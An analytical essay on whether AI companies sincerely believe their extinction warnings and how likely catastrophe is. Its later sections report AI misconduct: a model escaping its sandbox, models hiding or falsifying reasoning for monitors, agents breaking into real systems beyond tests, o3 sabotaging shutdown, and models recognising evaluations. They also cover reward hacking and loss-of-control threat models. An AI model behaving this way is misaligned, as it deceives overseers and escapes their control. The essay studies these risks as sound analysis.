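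The companies that issue extinction warnings are spending money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation, and the side that wants less regulation began with far more. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Google and Meta funded a $10 million committee for Californian elections, according to Transformer. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

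Andreessen Horowitz's policy is similar to Ng's. The firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI, leave development mostly alone and spare start-ups from rules written for large companies. Nvidia has concentrated on the right to sell its chips abroad. Its customers include several of the companies that publish open-weight models, and Transformer reported that China had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of its H200 chips. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz would both lose money if governments restricted open-weight models, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial interest has the same reason to discount what these two companies say about safety.

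### Huang's charge about existing law

*‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes Huang, the head of Nvidia, giving a different explanation of what the alarmed companies want: "They're actually not asking for more laws. They're asking to be relieved of the ..." Huang thinks governments should hold AI companies to existing laws before writing new ones for AI. In the same interview, he said he did not know the companies' motives.

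SB 53, the safety law that Anthropic endorsed, contradicts his claim. Its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit any existing legal remedy, so a person injured by an AI system in California can sue on the same grounds as before. The lower compute threshold that Anthropic requested would also add to the company's legal duties.

The case against OpenAI is stronger. In the spring of 2026 it supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for some disasters, including mass deaths, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under ordinary negligence law, a careless company can be liable even if it was not reckless. The bill was very nearly the exchange Huang describes, in which a company offers paperwork about catastrophe and gets protection from lawsuits. Anthropic opposed the bill,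 so the charge does not apply to the whole industry.

Huang's charge may also apply to a coordinated slowdown. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and a private pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement. To make one, companies would need either an exemption or government supervision. An exemption could be reasonable if the danger were real, but it would free the companies from an important law, and customers might pay more as a result.

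Federal preemption would also free companies from existing state laws. But the demand for it comes mainly from those who want AI development to go faster, including Huang. In December 2025 he said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. He objects to losing existing laws, but evidently not to losing the AI laws that California and New York have passed.

### Chinese models and national security

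The strongest current pressure against open-weight models in the United States comes from security concerns about Chinese models and has little to do with extinction. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which are often open-weight, cheap and easy to adapt. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reported that the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

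The chairs also recommended building up American open models. They were concerned about who made the models and how much American companies might come to depend on them. If they had objected to open-weight AI because it might kill everyone, their recommendation would make no sense, since a model capable of that would be as dangerous if it were American as if it were Chinese. Someone could accept their whole report and still agree with Ng that extinction is science fiction.

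The two arguments also lead to different laws. A legislator who feared extinction would restrict models before release based on what they could do, regardless of nationality, while one worried about China would restrict where people used certain models, and could do so long after release. The fear that terrorists might use a model to make a biological weapon is harder to classify. People usually call it a national security issue, but terrorists could use American models too, and such an attack is one of the routes to extinction that the warnings describe.

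Frontier companies have a commercial interest in the national security argument, since cheap Chinese models compete with theirs. OpenAI's recommendation in March 2025 would have removed some of that competition. But restricting Chinese models would also benefit American open-weight developers, so it would not simply favour closed models over free ones.

Stigler tested such arguments by asking whether a policy suited its stated purpose. The American government defended its oil import quotas as necessary for national defence, although they cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. He replied that a tariff would have protected domestic production more cheaply, and that the quotas made more sense as a gift to the industry. One can ask the same of the restrictions on Chinese models. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers need not send any data to China, so a fear of spying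 alone would not justify a general ban. Hidden flaws that testing may miss are a more serious worry, particularly in power stations or military software. The chairs' proposal is mostly limited to such uses. A ban that also stopped a restaurant from using a Chinese model to write its menus would be much easier to explain as protection for American AI companies.

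## Do the people who warn believe it?

Stigler's test of a policy also works for a speaker. One can ask whether he acts as he would if he believed what he says. Economists call an action a costly signal when someone who did not hold the belief behind it would lose by taking it. Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job applicants. An employer can learn something about ability from a degree only if less able people find degrees harder to get.

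Suppose that looking responsible is worth v to an AI company, in recruits, customers and goodwill, and that some safety measure costs it c. A company that believes in the danger also puts a value, h, on reducing it. A company that doesn't believe will take the measure only if v is greater than c. A believer will take it if v + h is greater than c. So the measure separates them only when:

v < c < v + h

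If the measure costs less than v, a cynic would take it too. If it costs more than v + h, even a believer will refuse, so an observer learns very little from the refusal.

Anthropic certainly gains something by looking responsible. Amodei wrote in his November essay that many of its recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He may well be right that it makes the industry safer, but it also offsets part of what Anthropic loses by being cautious.

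### Before there was anything to sell

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told a discussion group in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip humans, and that people should then expect the machines to take control. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task could design better machines still. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paper-clip example in 2003 and made the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

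None of them was selling AI. Bostrom's book sold well and his Oxford institute depended on grants, so Ng's point about non-profits applies to him a little, but hardly anyone was funding work on this worry in 2003. So the companies did not invent the idea. They could still be using an old fear that they don't share, so their founders' early writing is better evidence of what they believe.

Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and others founded OpenAI that December, and it did not sell access to a model until 2020. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is better evidence than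 the blog post because Altman was not writing it for the public.

In another email, from January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Altman and Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, because publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He added that sharing the science was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Critics of OpenAI can fairly quote this as proof that its early openness was partly tactical. But Ng claims that companies use safety as a public excuse for closing models when their private reason is commercial, and Sutskever gave safety as his reason in private, four years before OpenAI had a product to protect.

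But these founders also had incentives. Fear of Google's lead helped OpenAI raise money from Musk and attract researchers. At a 2015 conference, Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, which is close to Ng's description of him.

Amodei dates his worry to 2016, when he worked at Google. That year he and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its goal doesn't include keeping vases intact. They set aside more extreme scenarios, which they thought were likely to encourage imprecise speculation. The paper shows an early concern with misalignment but doesn't warn of extinction.

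Anthropic later made a decision that is harder to explain as marketing. Time magazine reported in 2024 that the company finished training a chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and captured the market. Few people knew of Anthropic's decision at the time, so it had little marketing value, and its commercial cost turned out to be enormous. Nobody could have known that summer how large the cost would be, and caution about an unfinished product may also have played a part. I would still consider the decision stronger evidence of sincere belief than anything the company announced in 2026.

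### People with no model to sell

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence public statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton and Bengio were first on the list of signatories, and many of the others were academics. Most of them gave up nothing by signing, so the statement is evidence of little more than what they were willing to say together. What some of them did separately is better evidence of what they believe.

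Hinton left Google that month, aged 75. He had previously thought that AI as capable as people was decades away, and his change of mind cast doubt on the value of his life's work. He has had financial ties to the industry. Google bought his start-up a decade earlier for $44 million, and he later invested in Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Those interests give him a reason to want AI companies to prosper, but Cohere's chief executive dismisses extinction fears, so Hinton is hardly repeating the firm's sales message.

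Before he became alarmed about AI, Bengio, a professor in Montreal, co-founded Element AI, which ServiceNow bought in 2020. In 2025 he started LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, with about $30 million from donors. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and has warned about losing control of it since at least 2014. He wrote a popular book on the subject, and his research centre has received millions of dollars from a foundation concerned with the risks of AI. Ng's remark that alarm brings in donations and attention therefore fits both men to some extent. But both were already eminent, and researchers with their skills could earn far more at a frontier AI company.

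Daniel Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back departing employees' shares. He therefore probably lost much less than he expected, but his refusal is still evidence of sincerity because he expected the larger loss when he decided. Coxon's resignation may be similar evidence, depending on what he gave up.

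Musk's record best supports the cynical view. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI. He had been warning about AI since 2014, so he probably didn't invent the fear for the letter. But a pause would have held back OpenAI while xAI was getting started.

### What OpenAI gave up

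Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might cross the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. That is a real sacrifice, because computing power is what frontier companies are shortest of.

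On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

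*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, which makes the timing suspicious. But the Wall Street Journal broke the story and OpenAI only confirmed it, so a publicity campaign seems less likely. A stronger objection is that OpenAI had commercial reasons for the delay, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. Even a company that thought extinction was science fiction might have shelved it to avoid angry customers and lawsuits. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it did not go without a new flagship for long.

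Altman's talk of a joint pause is even more ambiguous. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* on 11 September that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position might welcome a pause, particularly if its competitors had to pause too.

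### What Anthropic gave up

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also lists a pause in launching new frontier models and an experimental rule for models that Anthropic keeps for itself. Under this rule, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

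A pause in launches is not enough, which helps explain the waiting rule. A company that stops releasing models loses sales, but its researchers can still use the unreleased models to build better ones. Amodei worries that this process could speed up until models design their successors without human understanding, which people in the field call full recursive self-improvement.

In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), readers disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up by pausing. One wondered whether it had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company would expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety.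 Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so an independent evaluator may eventually be able to say who was right.

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo now leads, modelled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small because other research continues while pretraining waits. If Anthropic keeps the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

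Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model to a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. During the wait, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These results are not independent of each other, and they assume that AI research can accelerate in the way Amodei fears. The AI Futures Project also has a strong view about the right pace and wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

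A delay can be expensive even if it does little for safety. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a rival could launch a better model in that time and take customers. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. One morning's share price is poor evidence, and Amodei could not have been sure of the rise in advance. But if the announcement did make the company more valuable, its benefit to the company exceeded its cost, and a cynic who didn't believe the warnings would have made it too.

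### What employees say in private

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect some staff to say privately if executives were inventing the danger. The sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

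Several employees said their executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and researchers feared that those executives would choose profits over safety. Like Ng, they were alleging greed, but their complaint was that the executives were too calm. The sources were anonymous, so they gained no fame from speaking. Many presumably own shares, which might lose value after a report that their company can't release its best products.

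Mills's sources may not be typical, since employees who think the fears are overblown have little reason to call a reporter. The claim that the unreleased models are "far more powerful" than the public ones would also appeal to investors. Still, anyone who thinks the warnings are insincere has to explain why so many of the people who give them say the same things in private.

### Why they do not stop

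The obvious reply is that a company that believed its own warning would stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to perhaps 85, when the only sane thing to do is stop the car. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay selling shares. Transformer had already complained in January that Amodei warned of takeovers by undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in his company. It also reported that Anthropic was on track to raise $20 billion, twice its original target, and OpenAI up to $100 billion, and companies raise sums like that mainly to build more powerful models.

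Amodei answers that refusing to build AI would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, a doctrine he restated in September. He also thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July argued that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

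Whether this answer is reasonable depends on what the others would do. Leave the benefits of AI aside, and let q be the chance that rivals also stop if one company does. A company that cares only about avoiding catastrophe should continue if:

risk if it continues < q × risk if all stop + (1 − q) × risk if only it stops

A commenter on the LessWrong post supposed, for illustration, that the risk of disaster would be 20% if Anthropic led and 40% if someone else did. If a general halt would reduce the risk to 10%, stopping alone is the better choice only when the chance that it leads to a general halt is above two-thirds. So a company can believe in a one-in-five chance of disaster and still think it right to carry on. That isn't hypocrisy, though it sounds monstrous to people who never agreed to the gamble.

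But every company can cast itself as the safer one. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to do it more carefully, and Musk started xAI because he trusted none of them. They can't all be the safest, and each new company made the race more crowded and the argument for joining it more persuasive.

Some of the rivals may also be readier to slow down than the argument assumes. Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all backed Amodei's September essay by the evening it appeared. Public agreement is easy and did not bind any of them, but it weakens the excuse that no American competitor would cooperate. Competition from China is a better excuse. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a halt lasting years would use up the lead.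 Lifland accepts this but would still pause now, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, and would resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

The same argument doesn't explain why Anthropic offered so little. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but he chose 14 days for his own company. If the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic could have done much more without letting China catch up. Doing more would have risked losing customers to OpenAI, which is a commercial reason to hold back, although Amodei would say that a company without customers has no influence over anyone else's safety.

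### Invention, emphasis or error

If Ng means that the companies made the danger up, his claim fits the evidence badly. The fear is older than the industry, Altman and Sutskever expressed it in private before they had a product, and people who left the companies or never worked for them share it. No internal document has surfaced in which an executive who warns in public dismisses the danger in private, despite years of litigation and many disgruntled former employees.

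It is much easier to believe that executives emphasize their fears opportunistically. An executive can be truly afraid and also notice which fears are good for business, when to mention them, and which remedies his company can afford. Altman's pause came up when OpenAI was short of computing power, and Musk's came up when he was behind. Investors apparently liked Anthropic's delay. None of these people was necessarily lying, and they may not know how much each motive contributed.

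Self-deception probably matters here too, but it doesn't obviously push towards exaggeration. Ng has described how praise can make people more alarmist, but someone who hopes to get very rich by building AI also has a reason to think the danger is manageable. The most convenient belief for such a person is that AI is dangerous enough to need a careful company in the lead, but not so dangerous that the company should stop. Amodei believes almost exactly this. He may have reached that view by honest reasoning, which is consistent with the arithmetic above, but it deserves particular scrutiny when a founder holds it.

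The way people act on their warnings can't rule out that they are sincerely mistaken. Hinton, Kokotajlo and the anonymous employees could all believe what they say, make sacrifices to say it, and still be wrong about AI.

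## How likely is the catastrophe itself?

The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity depends on four claims: companies will build AI systems more capable than people; training will not reliably give those systems the aims their developers intended; a system with the wrong aims will have a reason to resist correction; and it will have the means to succeed. If all four are true, people lose control of AI. Extinction requires a further claim, because a system could escape human control and still leave people alive.

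### The argument for loss of control

The claim about capability rests mainly on the pace of progress. Bengio (2023) reminded a Senate forum, where Ng also gave evidence, that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). Nobody knows of a reason for progress to stop at the human level. A company that had trained a model as good as its best researcher could run thousands of copies, and if the copies worked on AI, the next model would arrive sooner.

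The claim about aims is less obvious, since developers choose what to train a model for. Russell (2023) told a Senate committee that people build machines to achieve objectives and then supply the objectives, such as checkmate in chess. That works when somebody can define the objective exactly. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

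Even a correct reward can produce the wrong aim. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Going right had always led to the coin during training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two aims. Companies train language models partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approve of. A model that aims to win approval will behave like one that aims to help as long as the checks are good enough, but checking gets harder as the work goes beyond what the checkers could do themselves.

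The reason to resist correction is the same as in the paper-clip example. Russell often illustrates it with a robot that is told to fetch coffee and can't do so if somebody switches it off. A robot that planned well enough would also have a reason to hide its plans until nobody could interfere.

Companies already let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) write and run code, send messages and use online accounts. A system that surpassed people at hacking and persuasion could copy itself onto other computers and pay people to do physical work. Two days after Coxon resigned, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near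 term", but in that quote he did not say whether anyone would die.

An uncontrolled system might kill people to take the land and energy they live on, or to stop them from building a rival. People who fear AI tend to spend less time on this step of the argument than on the others, perhaps because they would consider a permanent loss of control catastrophic even if everyone survived.

### The sceptics' case

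Ng has complained since 2023 that nobody can describe a specific route to extinction. RAND, an American research organisation, looked for one in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers found that killing everyone by any of these means would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over most of the planet, but they could not rule it out. An AI system would have to aim for extinction, gain control of physical systems, keep itself running without human maintenance and deceive people while it prepared.

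People who fear AI reply that a system more capable than any human would find routes to catastrophe that RAND's researchers did not think of. That is possible, but sceptics can fairly object that no evidence could refute this argument.

B. Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, makes a related point. He told Warrier (2026), in *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity*, that there is no "clean path" from developing AI to exterminating people, because a "long set of decisions" lies between a model's output and any effect on the world. Somebody has to connect the model to a power station, for example, and somebody else has to leave it connected after the first strange event. Suppose there are 23 such decisions, and each has an even chance of stopping the disaster. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is:

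(1/2)^23 = about 1 in 8.4 million

That is close to Ng's estimate, so a tiny probability doesn't require assuming that anyone is especially careful. But the result depends heavily on the checks failing independently. A company rushing to beat its competitors may get many decisions wrong for the same reason, and a deceptive system would try to defeat every check. If a single cause with a 1% chance of occurring would make all 23 checks fail, the risk is at least 1%.

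LeCun doubts that a machine would want control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate. Humans have both, they wrote, because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank, but machines did not evolve this way. The coffee robot is an answer to this, since it has no urge to dominate anyone. In an online exchange with Russell that year, LeCun replied that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that they could correct the objective when they saw problems. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether developers can write the safeguards and whether they will see the problems in time.

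Some theory supports LeCun's side. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell himself, showed that a machine can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting a well-informed person decide is worth 6 on average, because the person will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

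The machine's reason to defer gets weaker as it becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, going ahead is worth 9.8. Deferring to a person who never erred would be worth 9.9, but deferring to one who mistakenly stopped 5% of the good plans would be worth only about 9.4, so the machine would do better to ignore the switch. Nobody yet knows how to give a large language model the right kind of uncertainty and make it last.

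Some sceptics also doubt that the kind of AI these arguments assume is coming. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, traced most doomsday scenarios to the idea of a "God-like AI". Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani take a more moderate view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on raw ability. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

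Slow adoption protects people from dangers that come through hospitals, banks or power grids, because those take years to adopt new technology. It protects them less from a failure inside an AI company, which can start using a new model the day its training ends.

Ng's comparison with aircraft has a weakness too, since aviation could recover from its crashes. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) said that upcoming general AI systems would be different and that the approach of the last fifty years would not be enough. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that expects people to lose control of very capable AI by default. People can investigate now whether AI's failures are visible, survivable and early enough for engineers to learn from.

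### One in 10 million and one in ten

In his Senate statement, Ng put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly one in 10 million over a century, as Constantin noted. The best-known opposing estimate is more than 10% within a decade. Samrat X and Sharma attributed it to Coxon, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post in which Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, gave it. Hinton then told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable to him, but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

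With 8.2 billion people alive, Ng's figure amounts to 820 expected deaths and 10% amounts to 820 million. These are averages over possible futures, not forecasts of how many people will die. The two estimates differ by a factor of a million.

The estimates also cover different periods. If Ng's risk were spread evenly over the century, his figure for one decade would be one in 100 million, or 82 expected deaths, and the factor would be 10 million.

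Surveys and a forecasting tournament fall between these extremes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that invited everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Some respondents gave the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median answer was 5%, whether or not the question specified the next 100 years, and 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

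These medians show that concern is common among AI researchers, but they are poor measurements of risk. The median was higher for AI causing the outcome through loss of control than for AI causing it in any way, although the first can't be more probable than the second. Respondents' forecasts of progress were also very sensitive to wording. On average, they gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. The medians also don't translate into expected deaths, because the outcome includes disempowerment. Publishing AI research gives people no particular experience of forecasting disasters.

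The Forecasting Research Institute tried to correct for that in 2022 by bringing together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Despite their record, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. They gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

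| Estimate | Probability | Period | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2023 | 1 in 10 million | A century | 820 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | To 2100 | 31 million |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | To 2100 | 246 million |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (includes disempowerment) | A century | Not comparable |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | A decade | Above 820 million |

A more recent survey asked AI researchers about policy, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Someone could favour that even if they thought the risk of catastrophe was only 1%, or because they were worried about job losses, so the result is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

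None of these numbers comes from a model that anyone has tested against events. Shendruk rightly objects that the 10% figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn down every year, but humanity has never gone extinct. Her objection applies even more strongly to Ng's figure, because it takes a great deal of knowledge to be confident that something has less than a one in a million chance of happening.

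Breaking the argument into steps makes the numbers easier to judge. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each of six steps a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = about 5% by 2070

He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The factors are guesses too, but a critic can say which one is wrong. In an argument with four steps, the steps must average about 56% each to give a total of 10%, and about 1.8% each to give one in 10 million. Suppose someone allows an even chance that AI will surpass people within a century, and a one in ten chance that training will then go seriously wrong. To agree with Ng, that person would have to put the combined probability of the remaining steps at one in 500,000.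 Ng's figure therefore looks much too low, even to someone who finds Hubinger's far too high.

A little doubt also matters a lot. Someone who is 99% sure that Ng is right, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the true risk of catastrophe is 10%, should put the overall risk at about 0.1%, or 8.2 million expected deaths. Sceptics dislike this reasoning because any sufficiently frightening claim could dominate the calculation. The fair response is to ask whether the claim deserves even a 1% probability, which depends on what AI systems actually do.

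### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Early in 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without their developer's authority. In its June progress report (METR, 2026), METR sorted incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded the user's intended limits and how deceptive it had been. Deception matters because an agent that oversteps openly is much easier to correct.

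Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four later cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had given them one. An attack on what appears to be a practice target is weak evidence of bad aims. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarises a critic who says that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that explanation.

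The misconfiguration explains less of what happened at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

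These cases support the claim about aims, since the companies had not wanted their models to behave like this. They also support part of the claim about means. Ravindran's long set of decisions was fairly short in the institute's test, because people had made the important ones before the model started. But in each case the model was too aggressively pursuing a task that someone had given it. Nobody has shown that any of these models had a lasting aim of its own, or a plan to keep people from stopping it.

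The incidents are mixed evidence for Ng's hope that engineers will learn from failures. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case, which dated from January and was found only in August. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. When it replayed the scenario in October, newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were in a test, so developers may have fixed the behaviour or may have taught the models to recognise the test.

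Direct evidence of resistance to shutdown is older and harder to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of problems and warned it that the computer might shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when it was also explicitly told to allow it. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, repeated a version of the test and made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the sabotage disappeared. Most of it was probably confusion about which instruction mattered more, as sceptics would expect. But a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its task is still doing what Russell's coffee robot does.

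### How fast abilities are growing

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to finish each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models in November 2026, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Horizons that double that quickly grow tenfold in a year:

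2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = about 10

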